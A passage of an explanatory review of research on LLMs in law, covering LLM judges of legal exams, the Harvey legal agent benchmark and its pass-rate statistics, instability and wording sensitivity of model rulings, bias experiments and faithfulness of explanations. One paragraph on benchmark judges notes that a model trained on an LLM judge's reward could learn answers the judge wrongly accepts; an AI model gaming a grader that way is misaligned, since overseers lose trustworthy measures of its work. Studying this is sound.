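| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 28 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik, a small Polish model | 0 | 28 | 8 | 85 |

The committee failed all three models, but GPT-4o passed them comfortably. The committee found that GPT-4.1 had invented a legal problem, that Claude had cited provisions that don't exist, and that Bielik had dated its judgment before the appeal it was deciding. GPT-4o's marks for language were close to the committee's for the two larger models, so the disagreement was mostly about legal substance. The committee members admitted that the texts had looked right to them too at first glance.

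GPT-4o scored Bielik's fragmentary draft only three points below GPT-4.1's, while the committee scored it 29 points below. Strictness doesn't explain this discrepancy, though the committee may have been especially strict. It marked the models' work after the human candidates had finished, so it presumably knew that machines had written the drafts. The zeros also reflect a demanding standard, since the committee gave no credit for citing provisions that were already in the exam case.

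Research outside law suggests why bad answers can get such similar marks. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from a centre at the National University of Singapore, describes a test in which 14 LLMs judged feedback on faulty student programs. They recognised over 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. A judge that accepts 96% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones gives a model with true accuracy a an apparent accuracy of

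0.96a + 0.75(1 − a)

A model that is right 30% of the time would then score 81%, and one that is right 60% of the time would score 88%. Both scores look good, and the real gap of 30 points shrinks to about six.

Karp and colleagues conclude that it is premature to have LLMs evaluate legal work without thorough validation and a human check. Their evidence can't show that every LLM judge would fail, because it covers only three answers to one case, marked by a single model that was also the most generous in the LEXam comparison. Fan and colleagues had two lawyers refine the judge's instructions on trial answers before the test, and their questions came with a professor's answer that often listed the points to look for. The two results are compatible. The Polish exam shows how wrong an untested LLM judge can be, but an LLM judge can work well on the kind of answer it has been tested on.

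### Credit only for complete work

The rule for marking answers matters as much as who or what applies it. The legal AI company Harvey published its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes about 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of practice, with more than 75,000 criteria in all. Each task has a short instruction like one a law firm partner would give a junior lawyer, a folder of documents, and a rubric that lists the criteria for marking the result.

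In one task, a client wants to buy a fictional software company for $458 million. The agent has to find every clause that takes effect when the company changes hands, such as one that turns an exclusive licence into a non-exclusive one, and write a memo on the risks. The task folder contains eight important contracts and some less relevant documents. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues, with four to nine for each issue. They cover points such as the facts, the seriousness of the risk, the money involved and the recommended action.

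An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion, as in the research benchmark by Drozdov and colleagues. Grupen and colleagues defend the rule on similar grounds, arguing that a report finding eight of ten risks could miss the one that changes the price or causes trouble after the sale.

Another advantage of the all-criteria rule is that splitting one criterion into two doesn't change the result, because the agent still has to get both parts right. The share of criteria met, by contrast, depends on how the work is divided into criteria, and adding easy checks raises it. But under the all-criteria rule, a formatting mistake can fail a task just as a missed risk can. Law firms also expect to review a junior lawyer's draft, and as Toulme found, a draft can help without meeting every criterion. A low pass rate therefore shows how rarely a lawyer could send out the work unchanged, but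 is a much weaker measure of how useful it is as a draft.

A model's score depends heavily on whether it counts criteria met or tasks passed. In its July 2026 document on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model met 94.1% of the criteria but passed only 11.7% of the tasks when Harvey ran it on a private set of tasks. Harvey (2026) gives the same pass rate in its own announcement.

If the model had a 94.1% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, its chance of passing a task with 62 criteria would be

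0.941⁶² ≈ 0.023

or about 2%. The tasks average roughly that many criteria, so a pass rate of 11.7% suggests that failures cluster, with several in some tasks and none in others. Shorter tasks explain part of the difference, since a task with only 23 criteria would pass about 25% of the time.

Anthropic's own run on the public tasks rules out task length as the whole explanation there. Claude Opus 5 met 93.7% of those criteria and passed 23.6% of the tasks. No task had fewer than 23 criteria, and the median was 56. Even if half of the tasks had exactly 23 and the rest exactly 56, independent failures would give a pass rate of

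(0.937²³ + 0.937⁵⁶) / 2 ≈ 0.13

The real rate was almost twice that. Unmet criteria can be expected to cluster under such rubrics, because an agent that overlooks an issue fails every criterion for it. At 62 criteria per task, Claude Opus 5 would have missed an average of about four in each private task it failed, and all four could concern one overlooked issue. A partner who knew which issue was missing could fix the memo quickly, but finding out might mean rereading the contracts.

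### The newest scores and the hallucination check

In Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra's *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (2026), the best model in May passed 7.1% of the private tasks. Two other organisations now publish results on 120 private tasks from Harvey. One is Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models. In its *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), Claude Fable 5 had the top score in July, 14.2%, and 13 of the 28 models passed no tasks. In November, Gemini 4 Argon ranked first in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), passing 27.1% of tasks and meeting 96.3% of criteria.

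These results don't show whether the agents made things up, because a rubric lists only what a memo must contain. A memo could meet every criterion and also describe a clause that isn't in any contract. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* therefore adds a check of each document against the task's source files. A material hallucination, one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance, reduces the task's score to zero, while minor errors don't affect it.

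The table shows the results available in early December 2026 for four models, each at its highest setting in the Artificial Analysis test.

| Model | Criteria met (Artificial Analysis) | Material hallucinations per task | Score with hallucination check | Score without it (Vals AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% | 16.3% |
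| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% | 23.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% | – |

Of these four models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met the largest share of criteria but had the lowest score, with more than one serious invention per task on average. Muse Wonder Full, evidently the model Vals AI lists as Wonder Full, is well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in the Vals AI results and slightly behind it in the others. The hallucination check is a likely reason for the difference, but the two organisations also use different judges and software. Both warn against comparing scores across versions of the test. The score with the check is more informative for a law firm, because a memo with an invented clause could do more harm than one that leaves something out.

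The leading score, 20.8%, is also uncertain because there are only 120 tasks. Its 95% margin of error is about seven percentage points either way.

### How small marking errors change the pass rate

LLM judges mark these tasks too, and requiring every criterion makes their mistakes count for much more. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 1% of the criteria that a document really meets. A flawless document with 62 criteria would then pass with a probability of

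0.99⁶² ≈ 0.54

so the judge would fail nearly half of all perfect work, while the share of criteria met would fall only from 100% to 99%.

Two judges can also agree almost completely and still report very different pass rates. In 120 tasks with 62 criteria each, a judge makes 7,440 decisions. Suppose the second judge is stricter on 12 of them, each in a different task that meets all its other criteria, and the two judges agree on the rest. Their figures for criteria met differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, but their pass rates differ by 10 points.

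AI judges sometimes disagree about which tasks pass. Vals AI averages the pass rates from two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which together make 240 pass-or-fail decisions per model. Gemini 4 Argon's score of 27.08% corresponds to 65 passes. Because 65 is odd, the two judges can't have passed the same number of tasks. The two models tied for second place have 60 passes each, so Gemini 4 Argon's lead of about two percentage points comes from five decisions.

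Mistakes in the rubric have the same effect. Before the latest version, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no agent could meet. That is a tiny share of the thousands of criteria in the private set, but each one made its task impossible to pass. If all 17 were in different tasks, no agent could have scored above 86%. Some judges also couldn't see text that an agent had inserted or deleted with Word's tracked changes. Anthropic estimates that fixing this and another technical fault raised pass rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

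Differences in marking may also help explain why Claude Opus 5 passed twice as many public tasks as private ones while meeting nearly the same share of criteria. Anthropic used a single judge, its own Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Harvey's published method for its first results averaged marks from several model families. The tasks and the agents' tools differed too, so the effect of the judge alone is unclear.

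Using several models as judges reduces the influence of any one. Artificial Analysis now averages the marks of three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, and found that they hardly favoured their own companies' models. But judges from different companies can share a weakness, such as marking fluent legal prose too generously. In July, when Artificial Analysis still used a single judge, it checked that judge against a panel of other leading models. This kind of check can reveal a judge that disagrees with the rest, but only a comparison with lawyers, like the one for LEXam, can reveal an error that all the models make.

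Such shared errors could affect training as well as rankings. Harvey also trains its own model on tasks built like those in the benchmark, using an LLM judge's marks as the reward. A model trained this way could learn to give answers that the judge wrongly accepts, and its score would then rise on a benchmark with a similar judge even if its work had not improved.

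## What changes a model's legal decision when the law does not change

Researchers can detect some faults in a legal decision even when nobody agrees on the right answer. Suppose a model decides the forklift driver's case twice, with the same facts and the same statute, but with the driver's name changed from Kevin to Karen. If Kevin loses and Karen wins, something other than the law has affected the result. In all the experiments in this section, researchers keep the legally relevant facts fixed, vary something else, and see whether the decision changes.

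A model can give stable answers without giving good ones, as a program that always answers "loss" would. A thorough test therefore also varies something that should matter, such as a precedent, and checks that the decision changes. Researchers also need to know how often the answer changes when the question stays the same, because an LLM's output can vary by chance.

### Asking the same question again

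In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) compare leading LLMs to a Virginia judge whom the state's supreme court removed from the bench after he settled a child custody dispute by tossing a coin. They took 500 federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one. OpenAI's o1 condensed each appeal into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. They told o1 to make both sides' arguments equally strong.

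Three models then answered each question 20 times at a temperature of 0. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing the next piece of text. At 0 the model should always choose the most probable piece, so the same question should get the same answer.

| Model (2024 versions) | Questions with conflicting answers | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
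| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme can't say for certain why the answers varied, because the models are proprietary. One possible cause is that different servers add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. A tiny rounding difference can change one word of the analysis, and that word affects everything the model writes after it.

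A question counts as unstable if even one of the 20 answers differs from the rest. If a model picks the same party 95% of the time, the chance of at least one different answer in 20 tries is

1 − 0.95²⁰ − 0.05²⁰ ≈ 0.64

but two lawyers who each asked once would get conflicting answers only about 10% of the time. The percentages in the table therefore overstate how often a user would notice the problem, especially for GPT-4o and Gemini, which had many questions with just one or two stray answers.

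A legal expert read pairs of conflicting answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The answers differed only in how they weighed the arguments. One question depended on whether a limit on commercial speech went further than necessary, and the models concluded that it did in some runs and that it didn't in others. A lawyer who saw only one of these answers would have no reason to suspect that another run might favor the other side.

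These questions are harder than most because the judges disagreed about them and o1 was instructed to remove any difference in how well the two sides had argued. None of the models clearly did better than a coin toss at matching the court. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report that two of them did slightly better, but their margin of error, one percentage point, treats 10,000 answers as independent when there were only 500 different questions. With 500 independent answers, the margin would be about four points, and all three scores would be consistent with chance.

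They also tested o1 on 50 of the questions, and it gave conflicting answers to 14 (28%). Its temperature was fixed at 1, so some variation was expected. The newer models that answered the contradictory tax cases also changed some of their answers between runs. But the 2024 percentages are weak evidence of how often a current model would change its answer to an ordinary question.

### Asking it in different words

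Some US judges have asked chatbots what words in a legal text mean. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, one question was whether a landscaper's insurance for "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline. Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and found the answer helpful, although the court decided the case on another ground. In a later case, he asked three chatbots, ten times each, what "physically restrained" means.

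Repeating a question this way measures chance variation, but it doesn't show whether the answer would have changed if the judge had phrased the question differently. Jonathan Choi, a law professor, tested the effect of wording on five contract disputes that supporters of the method had used as examples, generating 2,000 paraphrases of the question for each. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports that the answers varied considerably with the wording across several models, training methods and ways of reading the output.

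Purushothama and colleagues used fewer wordings but many more disputes, asking 15 models about 138 invented insurance claims in nine ways each. One dispute was whether a GPS device damaged in a car counts as a car "accessory". One version of the question asked whether the policy covers the loss, "yes or no", and another reversed the order to "no or yes". Others asked whether the model agreed with a statement that the policyholder was covered, or swapped options A and B. These changes sometimes reversed a model's conclusion about coverage. A party with an interest in the outcome could therefore try several wordings and show the court only the one that helped.

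In an earlier survey, 1,338 Americans had answered questions about the same claims. The models' answers correlated at best moderately with theirs, and for some models only under certain wordings. This undermines the main argument for the method, that training a model on so much ordinary English makes its answers reflect how ordinary people use words.

The test probably made the models look worse than they would in practice, for two reasons. Some wordings contain double negatives, such as asking whether one disagrees that the policyholder is not covered, which people also find confusing. The models also couldn't reason before answering, because the prompt ended in a cue for the final answer and the researchers read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at that point. Fourteen of the 15 models were open, and the other was GPT-4.

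Researchers disagree about how sensitive modern LLMs still are to wording. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, found that much of the apparent sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. When an LLM judged the answers instead, scores varied far less between prompts. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 models as graders of other models' work, comparing how often a model's verdicts agreed when the prompt was reworded with how often they agreed when it was repeated unchanged. Rewording reduced agreement almost everywhere, so chance variation doesn't fully explain the inconsistency. Neither study used legal questions. Wording is likely to matter more on a close legal question than on one with a clear answer, because a small influence can change a decision that is almost evenly balanced.

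Kieffaber et al. (2025), in *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*, accept Choi's result and recommend Arbitrus, a classifier they built. They report that it gave the same answer to every paraphrase in a small version of Choi's test, which they call the defining test for a judge. But consistency alone can't qualify a judge, because a program that ignored the facts would also pass. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, conclude that LLMs are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

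### Sympathy and precedent in a war crimes appeal

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) varied one thing that should affect a legal decision and one that shouldn't. It repeated an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges and later on law students. The participants decided an appeal based on a real case before the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied an allied army that committed atrocities, and a trial court had convicted him of aiding its crimes. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove he had specifically directed his help at those crimes.

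Half of the participants received a precedent that did not require this proof, which supported the conviction, and the other half received one that required it, which supported reversal. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or Borislav Vuković, who showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions of the case (a 2 × 2 design) 25 times.

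The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. The percentages are calculated from the differences between groups that Posner and Saran report, so some may be off by a point.

| Precedent supports | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
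| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

GPT-4o upheld 98% of convictions when the precedent supported them and 76% when it didn't. Whether the defendant was sympathetic made no statistically significant difference. The judges, by contrast, upheld convictions far more often when the defendant was unsympathetic, and the precedent had no significant effect on them. Posner and Saran call GPT-4o and the students formalists, meaning that they decide by legal rules alone, and call the judges realists, meaning that considerations outside the law also influence them.

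Only about eight judges decided each version, so the evidence about them is thin. Nearly all of the sympathy effect comes from the first two rows, where the share rises from 40% to 100%. In the other two rows, the difference is only five points. The judges upheld the conviction more often when the precedent opposed it, which is unlikely to be how they treat precedents in general. The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so a judge could lawfully decline to follow it.

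When precedent supported reversing a conviction, GPT-4o still upheld it three-quarters of the time. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards upholding the lower court, since most real appeals fail. When they asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar instead of ruling as a judge, it disagreed with the conviction much more often if the precedent supported reversal, which fits their explanation. In this version, GPT-4o also endorsed the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often than the unsympathetic defendant's. Posner and Saran say this makes it more like the judges, although the effect they report runs in the opposite direction from the judges'.

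They also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. When they told it that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account, sympathy did not affect its decisions, and precedent no longer did. In the case with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent that supported conviction, they told it to adopt a series of judicial philosophies, including realism. It upheld the conviction every time and changed only the justification. The next section covers whether a model's written reasons reveal what influenced its decision.

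Posner and Saran then ran the experiment on six newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, at two temperatures each. All except GPT-4.1 came closer to the students than to the judges, though not always close. Gemini 3 Pro's rates, for example, differed from the students' by an average of 33 percentage points and from the judges' by about 60.

Sympathy affected some of these models. Llama 4 Scout was harsher on the unsympathetic defendant at both temperatures, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on the sympathetic one at one temperature and treated them alike at the other. GPT-4.1 tended to go against the precedent at a temperature of 0.7 but followed it at 1.0. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the signs of sympathy because the longest documents were too long for it and had to be summarized. But they also report that those signs were in the agreed facts and the briefs,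 which it received in full. The claim that LLMs ignore sympathy therefore holds for GPT-4o in this case but not for LLMs in general.

### Which state's law applies

Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes the case used in Posner and Saran's second experiment, *Silicon Formalism* (2026). A driver giving a friend a lift has an accident that injures the friend, and the court must decide which state's law applies. The experiment varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law on this point was a rule or a standard. A rule might always require the law of the place of the accident, while a standard might require the law of the state with the closest connection to the dispute.

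GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in every case, while 61 federal judges did so 52% of the time. If each judge decided one case, the margin of error on the 52% is about 12 points either way, so the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

The experiment isolated one technical question and graded it against a single correct answer, so the 52% doesn't mean that judges get half of their cases wrong. Grading this way is reasonable under a rule, but a standard is meant to leave room for judgment. A judge who gives more weight to the couple's home state than to the place of the accident may be disagreeing with the researchers, not making a mistake. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture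 Posner gave in April 2026, describes the judges' results as inconsistent, with occasional factual or legal errors.

### Better judge or worse?

One reading of these results is that the model is the better judge, because it applies the law in the same way whether or not people are likeable. This reading is strongest where the law sets one measurable goal. Posner and Saran cite a 2018 study of bail in New York, where the law tells judges to consider only the risk that a defendant won't return for trial. A statistical model predicted this risk better than the judges did. Using it could have cut the number of people jailed by about 42% with no increase in crime, partly because many judges also considered the seriousness of the offence.

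The other reading is that departing from rules is part of a judge's work. Legislatures can't foresee every case, and a judge who never bends a rule will sometimes produce a result that nobody wanted. Posner and Saran lean toward this reading. They point out that GPT-4o decided like the students, and that few people would want the students as judges. They conclude that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals, unless students are better judges than professionals.

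That argument is weaker than it looks. Students may be unqualified because they can't run a trial or tell when a witness is lying, but still be right to disregard a defendant's charm. The experiment tested only one skill, and it can't show that the judges were wise to depart from the rules. Overturning a remorseful man's conviction on a technical point while upholding an arrogant man's is hard to defend as a correction of a bad rule. A stronger test would use a case where following the rule leads to an outcome most lawyers consider absurd, and see who departs from it.

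Posner himself prefers human judges in close cases, more for accountability than for accuracy. If such a case comes down to a coin toss, he said in the lecture, a person should toss the coin, because people can then dispute the result. He expects judges to rely increasingly on AI without disclosing it, which would leave people unable to object.

In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) reject an assumption behind the first reading, that a model can take subjective choices out of judging. They consider the use of LLMs to find the ordinary meaning of legal words, and argue that even if every judge used the same model and prompt, the subjective choices would only move elsewhere. Somebody would still have to decide how much context to include in the question, and the company that built the model would have chosen its training text and the feedback that shaped its answers. Judges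 would become more consistent with one another, but they would all share the model's leanings, which are harder to see and challenge than a judge's.

Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* supports this point with 158,388 answers from five models about whether to break a contract when a better deal comes along and damages would fully compensate the other side. GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time, so both were extremely consistent but gave opposite advice. The models were asked for business advice, not a ruling, but a court that chose one of them would in effect be taking a side in an old debate about whether a contract obliges a party to perform or lets it pay damages instead.

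Pruss and Allen also argue that ordinary meaning isn't a fact that a survey or a model could discover. Lawyers who appeal to ordinary meaning ask what a *reasonable* reader would understand, and deciding what is reasonable involves a value judgment. Even a perfect prediction of public opinion would give a court no authority to decide a case by it. A court's decision can also differ from the meaning that models give, as it did in Judge Newsom's second case. All three chatbots said that physically restraining someone requires bodily contact or a device, but the court held that a robber had physically restrained a cashier by pointing a gun at him, and Newsom agreed with the decision.

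This critique is convincing for contested words and open standards, but less so for mechanical rules. Under a rule that always applies the law of the place of the accident, for example, a court has little left to choose once it has established the facts, and a model that applies the rule without error would be useful. Posner and Saran suggest a similar division, in which AI decides low-stakes disputes under clear rules and human judges review its decisions.

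### When one side argues better

Judges are supposed to respond to arguments, so a model that always ignored them would be unfair to the parties, but one that always sided with the more skilful advocate would favour parties who could afford better lawyers. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) examines how LLMs behave between these extremes.

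The experiment used 15 split appeal decisions, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, with the US ones drawn from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's collection. Because the judges in these cases disagreed, neither side is plainly right. Several LLMs of differing skill wrote arguments for each side. Other LLMs acted as judges and read the facts and one argument for each party. The facts and the law of each case stayed the same, so if the result depends on which LLM wrote the arguments, the judge model is responding to advocacy.

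Suppose a model finds for the forklift driver in 70% of runs when he has the stronger advocate, and in 40% when the company does. The difference in advocacy has shifted the result by 30 percentage points. A shift of zero would suggest that the arguments had no effect on the model's decision, and a shift of 100 points would mean that the result depended entirely on which side had the stronger advocate. Nobody has established what the right shift would be for a hard case.

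Most earlier research on how easily LLMs change their answers had one speaker trying to persuade the model. A court hears two opposing sides, and a model that accepts any confident argument can't accept both. Suttle and Lillis tested models with one speaker and with two, and found that adding an opposing speaker changes how persuadable a model appears. They also reversed the order of the arguments, because a model that tends to pick whichever side it reads last could otherwise appear to be responding to the quality of the arguments.

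The choice of countries also helps test whether models rely on what they learned in training. Training data probably contains far more American law than Irish law, so advocates should influence a model that relies on it more in Irish cases. With only five cases per country, though, one unusual dispute could create or hide such a difference.

It would be most worrying if a model responded more to style than to legal content. Suttle and Lillis therefore separate the two and compare the models' preferences with human experts' ratings of the same arguments. Skilled advocates influence human judges too, so a fair comparison would give models and judges the same cases and arguments. The earlier contrast between GPT-4o and the judges came from a case in which the quality of the briefs never changed, so it doesn't show which of them a good lawyer could sway more easily.

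### Mothers and fathers in a Czech divorce

The last thing to vary is who the parties are. Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, wrote a realistic divorce case under Czech law, which treats mothers and fathers alike. They asked four LLMs how the parents should divide their time with the children. In one version the parents were called Adam and Eve, and in the other Parent 1 and Parent 2. Each time, one parent had one of nine problems, such as heavy drinking, large secret debts or violence towards the other parent. Each model answered every combination 20 times.

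The version with neutral labels matters because the two parents weren't identical. Parent 2, who corresponds to Eve, had taken parental leave and earned less, and a court could properly take the first of these into account. The effect of the names is therefore

(Eve − Adam) − (Parent 2 − Parent 1)

where each term is the average share of time that the model gave that parent when he or she was the one with the problem.

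| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent 1 | Parent 2 | Effect of names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31% | 35% | 33% | 32% | 5 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 49% | 32% | 35% | 15 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 33% | 27% | 30% | 5 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 38% | 41% | 39% | 42% | 0 points |

Harašta and colleagues conclude that the models tend to favor the mother, but describe their results as preliminary and not yet tested for statistical significance. They write that every model gave Eve more time than the neutral version gave Parent 2, but Llama 3.3 gave her slightly less. Its preference for the second parent is the same with and without names, so these averages show no gender bias in that model.

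Claude's 15 points need checking before anyone relies on them. Its average share for a parent who repeatedly hurt the children was 8% for Adam and 67% for Eve, an implausibly large gap even for a biased model. For violence against the other parent, the shares were 27% and 68%, compared with 29% and 30% under the neutral labels. If Claude had written Adam's share first and the program had recorded it as Eve's, her true share would be 32%, close to the other three. The figures for two other problems also fit this explanation. The researchers generally kept only the extracted numbers, not the text of the answers, so nobody can confirm this from the published results. If the numbers were swapped, correcting them would remove most of Claude's apparent bias.

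### Bias from past decisions and bias from the model

Czech courts gave mothers sole custody in 86.6% of cases in 2012 and 64.5% in 2024, and the share of cases in which both parents received custody rose from 5.2% to 27.4%. A model trained on these decisions would predict more time for mothers. If it is used to forecast judgments, this may make it more accurate, and a father deciding whether to go to court would want to know his real chances. If it is used to recommend a fair division of time, it would repeat an old inequality in new cases. Its predictions could also be out of date if it was trained mostly on decisions made before the courts' practice changed.

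To separate copied bias from added bias, researchers need to know how courts treat mothers and fathers in otherwise similar cases. Suppose courts give mothers six points more time than fathers in such cases, and a model gives them ten points more. Six of those points could come from past decisions, but the model added the other four. The Czech custody statistics don't allow this comparison because they cover all divorces, including many in which the mother had done most of the childcare. The experiment shows that the names affect some models' decisions, but not whether those models are more biased than Czech courts.

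A classifier trained only on judgments can learn a court's habits, but an LLM is also trained on a great deal of text that has nothing to do with courts. *Beyond Words* (Scher, 2025) cites a 2024 study in *Nature* by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, which found that LLMs assigned harsher criminal sentences to speakers of African American English. Scher attributes this to racial prejudice in text collected from the web. This explanation doesn't require the model to have copied past sentences, so a model could add this bias even in a court whose own record was fair.

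Dialect also makes the bias harder to remove. A developer can replace Adam and Eve with neutral labels, but a statement in a defendant's own words may reveal their background in every sentence. Rewriting it in standard English would hide the dialect but might change what the defendant meant.

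## Whether a model's stated reasons explain its decision

If the forklift driver loses, he can read why in the tribunal's written reasons. The judge may have believed the company's lateness records, or held that the law doesn't protect a complaint made only to a supervisor. The driver could appeal against the second reason as a mistake of law. If a model's only output were "loss", he would have no reasoning to challenge. Medvedeva and McBride therefore think a legal explanation is essential if a model decides cases in place of a judge, or if people without a lawyer use it to estimate their chances. They think it is desirable but not essential for lawyers, who should work out their own reasons.

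An explanation is legally sound if it applies the right law correctly to the facts, persuasive if readers find it convincing, and faithful if it identifies what actually produced the output. It can have any of these properties without the others. Suppose a model predicts that the driver will lose because the text about his case is short, but writes that he failed to link his dismissal to his complaint. That reason could be sound and persuasive, but it isn't faithful. If the model instead cited the length of the text, its explanation would be faithful but have no legal value. The previous section described a legal expert who found nothing unsound in pairs of LLM answers that reached opposite results, so a model can evidently write a respectable justification for either side.

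*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines how LLMs explain refusals produced by a separate set of rules, and points out that an explanation can be faithful to those rules without telling the applicant what to do next. For example, if an application was late and also lacked a document, "you missed the deadline" is true, but applying on time next year without the document would fail again.

### Attention weights and removal tests

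Attention weights are the easiest explanation to produce, because a classifier calculates them anyway. They are the α values in the weighted sum described earlier, and software can highlight the words or paragraphs with the largest ones. But by the time the classifier applies these weights, each vector already contains information from the surrounding text. A large weight on "police" may therefore reflect something elsewhere in the text. *ILDC for CJPE* (Malik, Sanjay and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the Indian ILDC dataset, warns that attention scores don't necessarily explain a prediction.

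A removal test measures influence more directly. Researchers delete part of the text, run the model again and see how much the probability changes. Here is an invented example for the forklift case:

| Text the model receives | Probability that the driver wins |
|---|---|
| Everything | 80% |
| Everything except the complaint about the brakes | 56% |
| Everything except the lateness records | 86% |
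| Everything except the name of the driver's lawyer | 68% |
| Only the complaint about the brakes | 77% |
| Blank page | 50% |

The full text raises the probability 30 points above its level for a blank page. Removing the complaint lowers it by 24 points, or 80% of that increase, a share called comprehensiveness. The complaint alone raises the probability 27 points above the blank page, or 90% of the increase, a share called sufficiency. By both measures, the complaint is a good explanation of the prediction. But removing the lawyer's name also lowers the probability by 12 points, which is a problem because the name has no legal bearing on the claim.

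Removal tests can miss a reason that appears twice. If a second paragraph also described the complaint, deleting either one might change nothing, and it would wrongly appear that neither mattered. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* describes the same problem for decisions with several sufficient grounds, where no single ground is necessary. Deleting text also produces a document unlike those in the training data, so the model's output may change because of the gap as well as the missing facts.

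### Passages chosen by models and by experts

A removal test can show that a passage influenced the model, but someone with legal training has to decide whether it should have. Malik and colleagues had five legal experts predict the outcomes of 56 Indian Supreme Court cases and mark the passages that explained their answers. The experts averaged about 94% accuracy, and the best model reached 78%. To find the text that influenced the model, the researchers masked one stretch of 512 tokens at a time. They then masked single sentences within the stretches that had supported the prediction and kept the most influential sentences, about 40% of them.

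The text selected by both the model and a given expert made up only about a third of the text selected by either. This was partly because the experts differed so much that no single selection could match all five closely. Three marked a full line of reasoning, including whether the lower court had jurisdiction, while two often marked only the minimum needed to reach the result.

The most influential passages were near the end of the document, where the Court usually explains its decision. Highlighting them shows where the model found clues to the answer, but shows little about how it would get from the facts to a decision. Readers would probably still find the highlighted passages convincing, because a judge wrote them to justify the outcome.

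*Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network that reads the facts of a European Court of Human Rights case, picks about 30% of the paragraphs and makes its prediction from those. The network predicts which articles the applicant said the state had violated, which is easier than predicting what the Court decided.

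| Text used for the prediction | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All paragraphs | 72.8 |
| Selected paragraphs | 70.5 |
| The other paragraphs | 55.9 |
| Random guessing | 30.8 |

The selected paragraphs alone were nearly enough for the model to make its predictions. But the model also did far better than guessing with the paragraphs it had rejected, so the selection left out a good deal of relevant information. The two sets aren't fully separate either, because the paragraphs influence one another inside the network before it selects any.

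A lawyer experienced in such cases marked the relevant paragraphs in 50 of them. When the researchers took as many of the model's top paragraphs as the lawyer had marked, 54% matched the lawyer's choices, compared with 35% for a random selection. Some mismatches were clear errors, in which the model treated mentions of health problems and medical examinations as signs of a torture complaint without concrete evidence of one. Others were less serious, because the lawyer thought some of the marked paragraphs could sometimes justify an allegation without the rest.

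Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, found a similar gap when a model predicted whether the Court had found a violation. They used two methods to extract passages as reasons for a hierarchical Legal-BERT's predictions, and the passages scored well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. One legal expert then judged whether these passages supported a violation and were enough to establish one, and did the same for passages chosen by another expert. The model's reasons differed substantially from the experts'. The expert comparison covers only ten cases, all involving violations of the right to a fair trial or to private life, so it can't show how often this happens.

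If a model relies on legally irrelevant text, a faithful extraction method should show passages that a lawyer would reject, so a mismatch like this doesn't mean that the method has failed.

### Suppressing irrelevant cues in Strasbourg cases

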